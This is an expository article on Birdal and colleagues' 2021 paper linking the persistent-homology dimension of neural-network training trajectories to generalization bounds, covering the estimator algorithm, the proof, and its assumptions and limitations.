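# "Intrinsic Dimension, Persistent Homology and Generalization in Neural Networks" by Birdal, Lou, Guibas and Şimşekli (2021)

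## The generalization gap and the dimension of a training trajectory

In *Intrinsic Dimension, Persistent Homology and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Birdal, Lou and colleagues (2021) bound the gap between a neural network's training and test performance in terms of the fractal dimension of the path its weights take during training. They also give an algorithm that estimates this dimension from saved weights, and report that lower estimates correlate with better test performance.

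A neural network computes its predictions from a long list of adjustable numbers, the weights. Training looks for weights that give a low loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is on an example. Most networks learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or a variant of it. At each step the algorithm draws a random batch of training examples, works out the direction in which the batch's average loss rises fastest (the gradient), and moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

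$$w_{j+1} = w_j - \eta\, g_j$$

Here $w_j$ is the vector of all weights after step $j$, $g_j$ is the gradient on the batch, and the learning rate $\eta$ scales each update to the weights. Since a batch is a sample of the training set, $g_j$ differs from the gradient over the whole set by a random error, called gradient noise. A smaller batch size, meaning fewer examples per batch, tends to increase this noise, and a larger learning rate increases its effect on the weights.

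The generalization gap is the difference between a model's performance on its training data and on new data from the same source. In theorems it is $|\hat{R}(w) - R(w)|$, where $\hat{R}(w)$ is the average loss on the $n$ training examples and $R(w)$ is the expected loss on a new one. In experiments it is usually training accuracy minus test accuracy. A model with a small gap can still be poor, since a network that guesses at random on both sets has no gap.

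### Why counting weights does not help

Classical learning theory bounds the generalization gap for a whole class of models at once. If the class is too small to fit arbitrary data, a model in it that fits the training set has probably found a real pattern. This reasoning doesn't apply to modern networks, which have enough weights to fit even random labels, as Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They took CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories with 50,000 training images, replaced every label with a random one, and trained standard networks without changing the settings. A small version of the Inception network, with 1,649,402 weights, reached 100% accuracy on the randomly labelled training set and 9.78% on the test set, about what guessing gives. When trained on the true labels without the usual measures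 against overfitting, the same network reached 100% on the training set and 85.75% on the test set.

The same architecture produced gaps of 14 and 90 points. A bound that depends only on the architecture has to cover both, so it must be at least 90 points, which makes it useless for the smaller gap. Zhang and colleagues expect Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of how well a class of models can match random ±1 labels, to be close to 1 for such networks, which would make the resulting bound trivial. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that an informative bound has to use something besides the architecture, such as the norms of the weights, the geometry of the data or the bias of the training algorithm.

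Birdal and colleagues look to the training algorithm. SGD never visits most of weight space, so one can ask for the largest gap among the weights it does visit. Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026), in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, treat this restriction as the step that a whole line of recent bounds has in common. The set of visited weight vectors is the training trajectory. If $w_t$ denotes the weights at time $t$, and training time runs from 0 to 1, the trajectory is

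$$\mathcal{W} = \{\, w_t : 0 \le t \le 1 \,\} \subset \mathbb{R}^d$$

where $d$ is the number of weights. As a set it keeps no record of the order of the points or of how fast training passed through them. It can also cover just a chosen stretch of training, and in practice researchers take a stretch near the end.

### Box dimension

The size of such a set needs a measure that ignores the million or so dimensions of the space around it. Cover the set with balls of radius $\delta$, using as few as possible, and call their number $N_\delta$. The box dimension is the exponent at which this number grows as the balls shrink:

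$$\dim_{\text{Box}} \mathcal{W} = \limsup_{\delta \to 0} \frac{\log N_\delta}{\log(1/\delta)}$$

Strictly, this is the upper box dimension, because the formula takes the upper limit when the ratio does not converge. Birdal and colleagues use the largest number of disjoint balls centred in the set, which gives the same exponent.

For a line segment, halving the radius doubles the number of balls, so the dimension is 1. A filled square needs four times as many balls at half the radius, so its dimension is 2. The Koch curve has a dimension between 1 and 2. Its construction starts with a segment, replaces the middle third with the other two sides of an equilateral triangle built on that third, and repeats this on each of the four new segments without end. The curve consists of four copies of itself at a third of the size. Dividing the radius by three therefore multiplies the number of balls by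 four, and the dimension is $\log 4 / \log 3$, about 1.26.

Sets full of holes can have a dimension below 1. The Cantor set is what remains of a segment after removing its middle third, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on forever. *Dynamics, Complexity and Time Series Analysis* (2026) covers the set at stage $m$ of this construction with $2^m$ balls of diameter $3^{-m}$, which gives a dimension of $\log 2 / \log 3$, about 0.63.

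Unlike the box dimension, the Hausdorff dimension allows covers that mix sets of widely different sizes (Falconer, *Intermediate dimensions*, 2020), so it can be smaller but never larger.

An actual training run produces finitely many iterates (weight vectors saved after single update steps), and any finite set has box dimension 0. Joining the iterates with straight lines gives dimension 1 for practically every network. A value such as 1.6 can only describe an idealised continuous process that the saved iterates sample, so the theory needs a model of that process.

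### Heavy-tailed noise and the 2020 bound

Şimşekli, Sener and colleagues (2020), in *Hausdorff Dimension, Heavy Tails, and Generalization in Neural Networks*, supplied such a model and derived a bound from it. They started from measurements of gradient noise, which many earlier analyses had treated as Gaussian (normally distributed). Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban (2019), in *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks*, instead fitted stable distributions, a family with a parameter between 0 and 2 called the tail index, $\beta$. At $\beta = 2$ the distribution is normal. Below 2 it is heavy-tailed, which means the chance of a value larger than $x$ falls only like $x^{-\beta}$, so very large jumps are much more common and the variance is infinite. In their fully connected and convolutional networks, the estimated index was far from 2 in every case, and larger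 batches did not raise it. A follow-up, *On the Heavy-Tailed Theory of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), also found heavy tails in all its configurations. However, the 2020 paper cites work by Panigrahi and others in which Gaussian noise describes SGD well at very large batch sizes.

The simplest random path with heavy-tailed noise is the $\beta$-stable Lévy process. Its movements over separate time intervals are independent, and those over intervals of equal length have the same distribution, with tail index $\beta$. When $\beta = 2$, the path is Brownian motion, the continuous random motion of a diffusing particle. With a smaller $\beta$, it diffuses for a while, makes a big jump, and diffuses again around where it landed. The points it visits between big jumps form clusters separated by empty space.

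A rough count shows why this lowers the dimension. Over a short time $\tau$ the process typically moves a distance of about $\tau^{1/\beta}$. A unit of time contains $1/\tau$ such intervals, and the piece of the path in each one fits roughly into a ball of radius $\delta = \tau^{1/\beta}$. Covering the whole path therefore takes about $1/\tau = \delta^{-\beta}$ balls, which suggests a dimension of $\beta$. Large jumps barely change the count, because the path has no points between the start and end of a jump. At radius 0.01, covering a Brownian path ($\beta = 2$) takes on the order of 10,000 balls, whereas covering a path with $\beta = 1$ takes about 100. Blumenthal and Getoor (1960) proved the exact result in *Some theorems on stable processes*, and both machine-learning papers rely on it. With probability one, the Hausdorff dimension of the path equals the tail index $\beta$, however many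 dimensions the surrounding space has, provided it has at least two.

Training is not pure noise, since the gradient also pulls the weights towards lower loss. Şimşekli and colleagues therefore modelled it with a stochastic differential equation:

$$dw_t = P(w_t)\,dG_t + Q(w_t)\,dL_t - \nabla f(w_t)\,dt$$

Here the term with $\nabla f$ moves the weights to reduce the training loss $f$. The Brownian motion $G_t$ adds Gaussian noise, and the stable Lévy motion $L_t$ adds heavy-tailed noise. The matrices $P$ and $Q$ scale the noise, and the tail index of $L_t$ may vary with position and from one weight to another. Solutions of this equation are Feller processes, which in this setting means memoryless random processes that behave near each point like a Lévy process, with a drift and noise that depend on the point. If the process is regular enough around some point, an earlier theorem by René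 Schilling bounds the Hausdorff dimension of the whole path by an index of the noise at that point. For stable noise, this index is again the tail index.

The step from dimension to generalization gap is a covering argument. Suppose the loss lies between 0 and $B$ and changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance in weight space. Inside one ball of radius $\delta$ the gap then varies by at most $2L\delta$, and it is enough to control it at the $N_\delta$ centres. At a single fixed centre, the average loss over $n$ independent examples rarely strays far from its expected value. Demanding this of all the centres at once costs a term $\log N_\delta$, which is roughly the dimension times $\log(1/\delta)$. With $\delta = 1/(L\sqrt{n})$, and for large enough $n$, the result holds with probability at least $1-\gamma$:

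$$\sup_{w \in \mathcal{W}} |\hat{R}(w) - R(w)| \le B \sqrt{\frac{2\, d_H \log(nL^2) + \log(1/\gamma)}{n}}$$

where $d_H$ is an upper limit on the Hausdorff dimension of the trajectory, valid for every possible training set.

With 50,000 examples, $L = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.05$, the right-hand side is about $27B$ if $d_H$ is replaced by the number of weights in the Inception network (1,649,402), and about $0.03B$ if the dimension is 2. The first value is uninformative because the gap can never exceed $B$. The second is an illustration and not a guarantee for any real network, because $L$ is unknown in practice (though it enters only through a logarithm) and the theorem does not specify how large $n$ has to be.

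The argument above also treated the centres as fixed in advance, but a trajectory depends on the training data. The first theorem of the 2020 paper handles this by covering the trajectories for all possible training sets together. To do so, it assumes that the possible data points form a countable set. A second theorem needs only the dimension of the one trajectory that training produced, but it contains a constant for how strongly the trajectory and the data depend on each other, and it relies on a condition that Şimşekli and colleagues admit is hard to verify. They corrected a mistake in this theorem's statement and proof after the NeurIPS conference published the paper, so the later version is the one to cite.

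There is a further mismatch. The covering argument counts balls of one size and so needs the box dimension, but the theory of random processes delivers the Hausdorff dimension. Şimşekli and colleagues made the two equal by assuming Ahlfors regularity. This condition asks for a measure $\mu$, a way of spreading mass over the set, whose mass in every small ball scales with the same power of the radius:

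$$c_1 r^s \le \mu(B_r(x)) \le c_2 r^s$$

for all points $x$ of the set and all small radii $r$, with positive constants $c_1$, $c_2$ and $s$. Length on a segment satisfies it with $s = 1$. A filled square with a segment sticking out of it does not, because the segment would require $s = 1$ and the square $s = 2$. Paths of stable Lévy processes have equal box and Hausdorff dimensions, so the assumption is harmless if the model is right. For the trajectory of an actual network it is one more thing to take on trust.

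To measure the dimension, Şimşekli and colleagues further assumed that SGD diffuses around a local minimum, once close to it, like a Lévy process with fixed coefficients, and that all weights in one layer share a tail index. The largest index over the layers then bounds the dimension. They used this bound to estimate the dimension from the last of 100 passes through CIFAR-10, for VGG networks (a family of image classifiers) with 4 to 19 layers and 1.3 to 20 million weights, over a range of learning rates and batch sizes. The generalization gap rose with the estimate. The 4-layer network had far fewer weights than the others but a higher estimated dimension and a larger gap, the opposite of what the number of weights would predict. The ratio of learning rate to batch size, an older predictor, worked only for the 16- and 19-layer networks.

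Some of the estimates exceeded 2, which is impossible in the model; the paper attributes this to the estimator. It is therefore reasonable to read the values as a score that tracks the gap in these networks, but to be more careful about calling them dimensions. In a separate simulation that came closer to the theory, a stable process with a known tail index produced the weights of a ten-dimensional logistic regression, and the largest gap along the path shrank as the index fell. But that path did not depend on the data, so the simulation avoided the dependence that makes real training hard to analyse.

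Birdal and colleagues wanted to keep the bound without assuming Ahlfors regularity, the Feller-process model of training, or diffusive behaviour near a minimum. They also wanted a measure that training could minimise, which the tail-index estimates did not allow. They chose the persistent homology (PH) dimension, which equals the box dimension for every bounded set of weights, so they no longer needed the Hausdorff dimension. They kept the condition on how strongly the trajectory depends on the data.

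## How to compute the PH dimension of a training run

Persistent homology describes how the shape of a set of points changes with the scale at which one looks at it. The PH dimension uses only the simplest version, order 0, which tracks clusters. Each of $k$ points is the center of a ball whose radius $r$ grows from zero. At $r=0$, every point is its own cluster. When balls from two clusters touch, the clusters merge, so after $k-1$ merges a single cluster remains. Since every cluster starts at $r=0$, its lifetime is the value of $r$ at which it merges into another.

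Suppose four points lie on a line at 0, 1, 3 and 7. The first two merge at distance 1, the third joins them at distance 2, and the fourth at distance 4. These three distances are also the link lengths of the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that joins all the points. The two sets of numbers match for every finite set of points because of how Kruskal's algorithm, a standard way to build the tree, works. It goes through the pairs of points from the closest to the furthest and adds a link whenever the two points are still in different clusters, so each link merges two clusters at a distance equal to its length.

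Two balls touch when their radius is half the distance between their centres, so one can record either the radius or the distance. One common construction, the Čech complex, gives half the link lengths, and another, the Vietoris–Rips complex, gives the full lengths (Tan, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2024, *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization*). The algorithm below shows why the choice doesn't affect the dimension.

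### From link lengths to a dimension

The lifetime sum of a finite set $W$ adds up the link lengths $|e|$ of its minimum spanning tree $T(W)$, each raised to a power $\alpha$:

$$E_\alpha(W) = \sum_{e \in T(W)} |e|^\alpha$$

For the four points above, the lifetime sum is 7 at $\alpha = 1$ and 21 at $\alpha = 2$. The PH dimension of a bounded set $\mathcal{W}$ is the smallest $\alpha$ above which the lifetime sums of all finite subsets of $\mathcal{W}$ stay below some fixed limit.

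For example, if $k$ points form a regular grid on a square with sides of length 1, their minimum spanning tree has $k-1$ links, each as long as the grid spacing, $1/(\sqrt{k}-1)$.

| Points $k$ | Link length | Lifetime sum, $\alpha = 1$ | Lifetime sum, $\alpha = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1/9 | 11 | 1.22 |
| 400 | 1/19 | 21 | 1.11 |
| 2,500 | 1/49 | 51 | 1.04 |
| 10,000 | 1/99 | 101 | 1.02 |

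The sum grows without limit at $\alpha = 1$ and settles near 1 at $\alpha = 2$. For powers in between, it grows roughly like $k^{1-\alpha/2}$, so the threshold is 2, the box dimension of the square.

In *The minimal spanning tree and the upper box dimension*, Kozma, Lotker and Stupp proved that this threshold equals the box dimension for every metric space. They first take $N_\delta$ disjoint balls of radius $\delta$ centred in the set. The centres are at least $\delta$ apart, so every link between them is at least that long, and the lifetime sum is at least about $N_\delta\,\delta^\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is below the box dimension, this quantity is unbounded as $\delta$ shrinks. They then put a ball of radius $\delta/3$ around one end of each link longer than $\delta$ and show that these balls can't overlap. A set with few disjoint balls therefore has few long links, so the lifetime sum stays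 bounded for any $\alpha$ above the box dimension. Benjamin Schweinhart later extended the idea to persistent homology of higher orders, which tracks holes and cavities, and found conditions under which the equality still holds. Birdal and colleagues use only order 0, for which the equality always holds.

### The algorithm

Nobody can check every finite subset of a trajectory. Algorithm 1 in the 2021 paper instead measures how fast the lifetime sum grows with the number of points:

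1. Save $K$ iterates from the chosen stretch of training.
2. Draw a random subsample of $k$ iterates, starting from a chosen minimum size.
3. Compute its lifetime sum $E_\alpha$.
4. Increase $k$ by a fixed step and repeat until $k$ reaches $K$.
5. Fit a straight line to $\log E_\alpha$ against $\log k$ and call its slope $m$.
6. Return $\alpha/(1-m)$.

The formula in the last step follows from the growth rate seen on the grid. If the lifetime sum grows like $k^{1-\alpha/d^\star}$ for a set of dimension $d^\star$, the slope is $m = 1 - \alpha/d^\star$, so $d^\star = \alpha/(1-m)$. Multiplying all the lifetimes by a constant shifts the line up or down without changing its slope, so neither halving the link lengths nor multiplying all the weights by a constant changes the estimate.

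On the grids with 100 and 400 points and $\alpha = 1$, the slope is

$$m = \frac{\log 21 - \log 11}{\log 400 - \log 100} \approx 0.466$$

and the estimate is $1/(1-0.466) \approx 1.87$. The two larger grids give a slope of about 0.493 and an estimate of 1.97. The shortfall is an edge effect: the tree length is $\sqrt{k}+1$, and the extra 1 matters less as $k$ grows.

A rough calculation shows how the estimate depends on the path of the iterates. Suppose they follow a random walk in very many dimensions, so that the distance between two iterates grows like the square root of the number of steps between them. The tree then mostly links neighbours in time. In a subsample of $k$ out of $K$ iterates, neighbours are about $K/k$ steps apart, so each link has length about $\sqrt{K/k}$ and the whole tree has length about $\sqrt{Kk}$. The slope is therefore 1/2 and the estimate is 2, the dimension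 of Brownian motion. If the weights instead drift in a straight line at constant speed, the tree length hardly depends on $k$, so the slope is near 0 and the estimate is near 1. If all iterates are equally far apart, the slope is about 1 and the estimate, $1/(1-\text{slope})$, diverges.

Near that extreme, small errors in the slope $m$ cause large errors in the estimated dimension. At $\alpha = 1$, slopes of 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80 give estimates of 3.3, 4 and 5. In general, a small error in $m$ changes the estimate by about $(d^\star)^2/\alpha$ times as much, so at $\alpha = 1$ an error of 0.01 shifts an estimate of 2 by 0.04 and an estimate of 5 by 0.25. This matters for real networks. In one set of runs that Birdal and colleagues plot for a nine-layer convolutional network on MNIST (images of handwritten digits), the estimates range from 1.25 to 2.10, which corresponds to slopes between 0.20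 and 0.52. Their plots for AlexNet, a larger image classifier, on the 100-category dataset CIFAR-100 show estimates only between 2.3 and 2.6. The corresponding slopes lie between about 0.57 and 0.62, so an error of a few thousandths in the slope can change which of two runs has the higher estimate.

### Which way the inequality runs

The justification for the algorithm is Proposition 2 of the 2021 paper. Let $d^\star$ be the PH dimension of the trajectory. For every $\varepsilon > 0$ and every positive $\alpha$ below $d^\star + \varepsilon$, there is a constant $D$ such that any $k$ points $W_k$ of the trajectory satisfy

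$$E_\alpha(W_k) \le D\, k^{\,1 - \frac{\alpha}{d^\star + \varepsilon}}$$

The result follows from Proposition 21 of *Fractal Dimension and the Persistent Homology of Random Geometric Complexes* (Schweinhart, 2018). The proposition combines the facts that a tree on $k$ points has only $k-1$ links and that few of these links can be long if the set has few disjoint balls.

The inequality is a ceiling on growth. After taking logarithms, it limits the long-run slope of $\log E_\alpha$ against $\log k$:

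$$m \le 1 - \frac{\alpha}{d^\star + \varepsilon}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\alpha}{1-m} \le d^\star + \varepsilon$$

Since $\varepsilon$ can be as small as one likes, $\alpha/(1-m)$ is at most $d^\star$. The slope therefore gives a lower bound on the dimension.

Birdal and colleagues describe the result as a way to estimate an upper bound. They print the inequality $d^\star + \varepsilon \le m/(1-\alpha)$, which has the wrong direction and the wrong formula, and is undefined at $\alpha = 1$, the value they use. They then switch to $\alpha/(1-m)$, saying it is often close to the dimension. The proceedings version has the same wording and formula. The error doesn't affect Algorithm 1, which uses the right expression, but it does affect what one can conclude from the output, because a generalization bound that increases with the dimension needs an upper limit on the dimension, and the slope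 doesn't provide one.

The estimate can be too low. For example, a long segment joined to a tiny filled square has box dimension 2 because of the square, but if nearly all sampled points lie on the segment, the tree length barely grows with $k$ and the estimate is close to 1. The PH dimension is defined by the worst case over all finite subsets, whereas the algorithm uses random subsets, so its estimate depends on where the iterates are dense.

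Schweinhart showed that if the points are independent draws from an Ahlfors regular measure (one whose mass in small balls scales with the same power $s$ of the radius everywhere) and $\alpha$ is below $s$, then with high probability the lifetime sum stays between two constant multiples of $k^{1-\alpha/s}$. The estimate then converges to $s$, which is also the box dimension. Without regularity, the slope-based dimension is still at most the box dimension of the set, which agrees with the derivation above.

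The condition can be weakened slightly, since the lower half of the result requires regularity only on a part of the set with positive mass, but it can't be dropped. Schweinhart reports computations on several chaotic attractors (sets on which chaotic systems settle) where each $\alpha$ appears to give a different dimension, so these dimensions could not all equal the box dimension. Even under Ahlfors regularity, the points on the log-log plot need not form a straight line. Schweinhart constructed a regular set similar to the Cantor set for which the lifetime sum, divided by its expected growth, keeps oscillating between two levels. The slope is correct in the limit but can be inaccurate over a limited range of $k$.

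Reading the output of Algorithm 1 as the dimension of the trajectory therefore requires Ahlfors regularity or something close to it. Birdal and colleagues are right that neither their bound nor the equality of PH and box dimension requires regularity. Reading the output this way also requires points that behave like independent draws, but iterates from a single run depend on one another, and subsampling them at random doesn't remove that dependence.

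### Choices to make and report

The theory requires the power $\alpha$ to be below the dimension. Birdal and colleagues assume that the dimension exceeds 1 and set $\alpha = 1$, which makes the lifetime sum equal to the length of the tree. If the assumption fails, the lifetime sum stops growing, the slope goes to 0 and the estimate goes to 1, whatever the true dimension. An estimate close to 1 is therefore a reason to repeat the computation with a smaller $\alpha$.

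The 2021 experiments used 1,000 iterates for AlexNet and 200 for the other networks. The main text takes them from just before convergence, while the supplement describes training to convergence and then running another 200 steps. Later work, starting with *Generalization Bounds using Data-Dependent Fractal Dimensions* (Dupuis, Deligiannidis and Simsekli, 2023), follows the second procedure with 5,000 steps. Dupuis and colleagues suspect that runs with high learning rates and small batches need more points, because the estimated dimension correlated less strongly with the generalization gap in those runs. To test whether it matters which iterates are used, Tan and colleagues trained for 15,000 steps after convergence and compared the estimates from three successive blocks of 5,000. The differences were small and had no consistent sign, and the order of the networks changed little. This supports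 using 5,000 iterates as a sample of late training, although it can't show that the estimates have converged to the true dimension.

Storing more iterates also takes more space. For a network the size of the small Inception model, with 1.65 million weights at four bytes each, 200 iterates take about 1.3 gigabytes and 5,000 take 33 gigabytes. The user also chooses the minimum subsample size and the step between sizes. With evenly spaced sizes, most points fall near the right-hand end of the logarithmic axis, so the large subsamples dominate the fit.

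**The distance.** Birdal and colleagues use the ordinary Euclidean distance between weight vectors. Dupuis and colleagues replace it with a loss-based distance, the average difference of the two networks' losses on the training examples $z_1, \dots, z_n$:

$$\rho_S(w, w') = \frac{|L_1(w) - L_1(w')| + \dots + |L_n(w) - L_n(w')|}{n}$$

where $L_i(w)$ is the loss on example $z_i$ of the network with weights $w$. Two different weight vectors can be at distance zero, for instance when one results from the other by a symmetry of the network. Mathematicians call such a distance a pseudo-metric, and Dupuis and colleagues proved that the PH dimension still equals the box dimension for it. The algorithm stays the same, with a list of $n$ losses in place of each weight vector.

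This distance has the advantage of being affected only by movements that change the losses. It also removes the assumption that the loss changes by at most a fixed amount per unit of distance in weight space. However, it requires evaluating the loss of every iterate on every example, which means 250 million evaluations for 5,000 iterates and the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Using a random subset of the data can reduce this number. In tests with fully connected networks on MNIST and on California house prices, 40% of the examples gave almost the same estimates as the full set. For classifiers, the loss must be continuous, such as cross-entropy, which penalises low probability on the correct label. Counting errors as 0 or 1 would allow only finitely many lists of losses, so the dimension would be 0.

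Birdal and colleagues compared ordinary least squares with three ways of fitting the line that are less sensitive to outliers. RANSAC fits lines to random subsets of the points and keeps the one that passes close to the most points, while the Huber and Tukey estimators give outliers less weight. The differences on simulated data were negligible. They used RANSAC because it was marginally better, but least squares is easier to reproduce because it involves no random choices.

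**Computing time.** The 2021 paper used Ripser to compute persistent homology. It gives a running time of $O(k^w)$, with $w < 2.4$, for a subsample of $k$ iterates, based on general methods for persistent homology. For order 0, a minimum spanning tree is enough, and standard algorithms find it in $O(k^2)$ time once the distances are known. With millions of weights, computing the distances takes longer than building the tree, but you only need to compute them once for all $K$ iterates because every subsample can reuse them.

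### Tests on data with a known dimension

Birdal and colleagues tested the estimator on simulated stable Lévy processes, the heavy-tailed random paths of the 2020 model, whose dimension equals their tail index. The paths were in 128 dimensions, had tail indices from 1 to 2, and contained 100 to 1,500 points. The estimates followed the true dimension but were slightly too high, and they became smoother with more points. The slope is guaranteed to give a lower bound only in the limit, so an estimate from a finite sample can be above or below the true dimension.

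Birdal and colleagues also ran other estimators on these heavy-tailed paths. TwoNN, which uses the ratio of each point's distances to its two nearest neighbours, did worse than the PH estimate because it assumes that the density of points is roughly constant over that range, which is not true of heavy-tailed paths. Estimates from principal component analysis, which finds the main straight directions of variation, were so far off that they didn't fit on the plot. The correlation dimension, which measures how quickly the share of point pairs within a given distance grows with that distance, was only slightly less accurate than the PH estimate. This agrees with tests on known fractals by Schweinhart and Jonathan Jaquette, in which the two methods had about the same accuracy and speed and both clearly beat direct box counting. The reason to use persistent homology is therefore more its link to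 the box dimension in the theorem than a large gain in accuracy.

In a further test with 200 and 750 points, Birdal and colleagues varied $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 2.5. The estimates were high for small $\alpha$, lower in the middle, and high again for large $\alpha$. The rise at large $\alpha$ follows from the formula, because once $\alpha$ exceeds the dimension, the slope goes to 0 and the estimate approaches $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 1$ the estimates were reasonably close to the true dimension. A better value of $\alpha$ may exist for each process, but finding it requires knowing the true dimension, which is unknown for a neural network.

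TwoNN can do well on 100 to 1,000 points drawn at random from spheres of dimension up to about 30, because the density is even. Birdal and colleagues report that their estimator also works on these samples. High dimensions are still hard for their estimator because the slopes are so close together. At $\alpha = 1$, dimensions of 25 and 30 correspond to slopes of 0.960 and 0.967.

Both kinds of test data suit the method. The sphere samples meet Schweinhart's conditions, and the Lévy paths come from the model of training that the 2021 paper aimed to avoid. The simulations therefore support the estimator on regular sets of low dimension, but they can't show how accurate it is on the path of a real network, where there are millions of weights and the true dimension is unknown.

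## What the generalization bound guarantees and what it assumes

The reason to estimate the PH dimension is Proposition 1 of the 2021 paper, which bounds the generalization gap in terms of it. The proposition concerns a trajectory $\mathcal{W}$ that is compact (bounded and closed). The loss must lie between 0 and $B$, and it must change by at most $L$ per unit of Euclidean distance in weight space, which is the Lipschitz condition. An assumption called H1 limits how strongly the trajectory depends on the training data, through a constant $M \ge 1$. If $n$ is sufficiently large, then with probability at least $1-\gamma$ over the random draw of the $n$ training examples,

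$$\sup_{w \in \mathcal{W}} |\hat{R}(w) - R(w)| \le 2B\sqrt{\frac{(\dim_{\text{PH}}\mathcal{W} + 1)\,\log^2(nL^2)}{n} + \frac{\log(7M/\gamma)}{n}}$$

The left-hand side of the bound is the largest generalization gap at any point on the trajectory. The right-hand side uses the dimension of the single trajectory that training produced and does not include the number of weights.

### The proof

Birdal and colleagues need only a few lines, because they reuse the proof of the second theorem in the 2020 paper. The full argument by Şimşekli and colleagues adapts the covering argument for fixed centres to centres that depend on the data:

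1. **Cover the trajectory.** Fix a grid in weight space before seeing any data, fine enough that balls of radius $\delta$ around its points cover the whole space. The grid points whose balls touch the trajectory are the centres, and $N_\delta$ is their number.
2. **Control the error at the centres.** For a single fixed weight vector, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a gap of $\varepsilon$ or more to $2\exp(-2n\varepsilon^2/B^2)$. The data influence which grid points become centres, so this inequality alone is not enough. Under H1, the chance that a grid point is a centre and also has a large gap is at most $M$ times the product of the two separate chances. Adding these up over the grid gives roughly $2MN_\delta\exp(-2n\varepsilon^2/B^2)$.
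3. **Extend the result to the whole trajectory.** By the Lipschitz condition, moving from a centre to any point in its ball adds at most $2L\delta$ to the gap. With $\delta = 1/(L\sqrt{n})$ this is $2/\sqrt{n}$.
4. **Count the balls.** For small $\delta$, $\log N_\delta$ is at most about the box dimension times $\log(1/\delta)$.
5. **Change the dimension.** The box dimension of a bounded set equals its PH dimension.

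Most of the slack comes from step 4. The box dimension is defined as a limit, and the speed of convergence can depend on the training set and on $n$. Şimşekli and colleagues therefore exclude a small fraction of possible training sets and show that convergence is uniform over the rest, up to an error. In effect, they add $c_n \log n$ to the dimension, where $c_n$ goes to zero at an unknown speed. Once $c_n is small enough, the extra 1 and the squared logarithm in the final formula cover the error.

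### What the formula gives in numbers

Take $B = M = 1$, $n = 50{,}000$ and $\gamma = 0.05$. The bound then depends on the dimension and on $L$:

| Dimension | $L$ | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 3.13 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 3.5 | 1 | 0.21 |
| 4.20 | 1 | 0.22 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 97 |
| 3.5 | 1,000 | 0.47 |
| 3.5 | 1,000,000 | 0.73 |

Like the 2020 bound, this one is informative when the dimension is only a few and useless when it is a million. But it changes little across the range of dimensions one might measure on real networks. Increasing the dimension from 3.13 to 4.20 raises the bound by only about 12%.

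None of these numbers is a guarantee for an actual network, because the real $L$ and $M$ are unknown. Dupuis and colleagues cite earlier work in which the Lipschitz constants of fully connected networks typically grow polynomially with width and exponentially with depth, even when the weights stay in a bounded region. The logarithm in the bound reduces the effect of a large $L$ but, as the table shows, doesn't remove it.

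Nobody has checked whether 50,000 examples are "sufficiently large" either. If $c_n$ were zero, the proof would give about 0.024 for dimension 3.5 and $L = 1$, so most of the 0.21 is an allowance for slow convergence. In the proof as written, this allowance is almost certainly too small. Step 1 keeps every grid point within $\delta$ of the trajectory, and even a single weight vector has roughly $4^d$ of them around it, where $d$ is the number of weights. This factor doesn't change the dimension, because it stays the same as $\delta$ shrinks. But with a million weights its logarithm is about 1.4 million, while $\log^2 n$ is 117. Keeping only as many centres as are needed to cover the trajectory would avoid the problem, and later papers do this.

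### How strongly the trajectory depends on the data

H1 concerns two kinds of events. Let $A$ be any event about the losses on the training set, and $B'$ any event about which grid points lie near the trajectory. H1 requires

$$P(A \cap B') \le M\, P(A)\, P(B')$$

The table above describes the case $M = 1$, in which the network's trajectory is independent of its training losses. $M$ is larger for any network that learns.

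Later papers use total mutual information in place of $\log M$. For a training set $S$ and its trajectory $\mathcal{W}$ it is

$$I_\infty(S, \mathcal{W}) = \log \sup_E \frac{P_{S,\mathcal{W}}(E)}{(P_S \otimes P_{\mathcal{W}})(E)}$$

The numerator is the probability that a training set and the trajectory it produced have some joint property $E$. The denominator is the probability of the same property when the trajectory comes from an independent training set. The supremum is the largest value of this ratio over all such properties. In *Uniform Generalization Bounds on Data-Dependent Hypothesis Sets via PAC-Bayesian Theory*, Dupuis, Viallard and colleagues (2024) compare the bounds and treat the 2020 constant as roughly the total mutual information between the data and the centres. They consider such terms generally impossible to compute.

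One can still work out a minimum for a network that fits its training set perfectly, such as the small Inception network of Zhang and colleagues, with its test accuracy of 85.75%. Let $E$ be the property that every weight vector in a late stretch of training classifies the whole training set correctly. For a matched pair this is practically certain. For a mismatched pair, the network has to get 50,000 new images right, which has a probability of at most about $0.8575^{50{,}000}$ if all runs reach similar test accuracy. The total mutual information is then at least

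$$50{,}000 \times \log(1/0.8575) \approx 7{,}700$$

With $\log M = 7{,}700$ and $L = 1$, the bound is 0.81 for dimension 3.5 and 0.79 for dimension 0, while the actual gap is 0.14. The dimension therefore has almost no influence on the bound once $M$ has a realistic size. For the same network trained on random labels, the minimum $\log M$ rises to about 116,000 and the bound to about 3, so the theorem can hold for a network that memorises its training set even if its trajectory has a low dimension.

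Of two training runs, the one with the lower dimension has the lower bound only if $L$ and $M$ are similar in both, and changing the learning rate or batch size could alter either. Even then, its generalization gap may not be smaller, because the bound only limits how large the gap can be.

### The loss and the point at which it is measured

The proposition bounds the worst gap on the training trajectory, whereas Birdal and colleagues measure training accuracy minus test accuracy at the end of training. The worst-case bound is stronger because it also covers the final weights. But the final gap could in principle vary a lot while the worst one stays the same.

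Accuracy isn't a Lipschitz loss, since a tiny change in the weights can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, varies smoothly but has no upper limit, so it violates the boundedness condition. Capping it would give a finite $B$, but $L$ would still be unknown and possibly huge.

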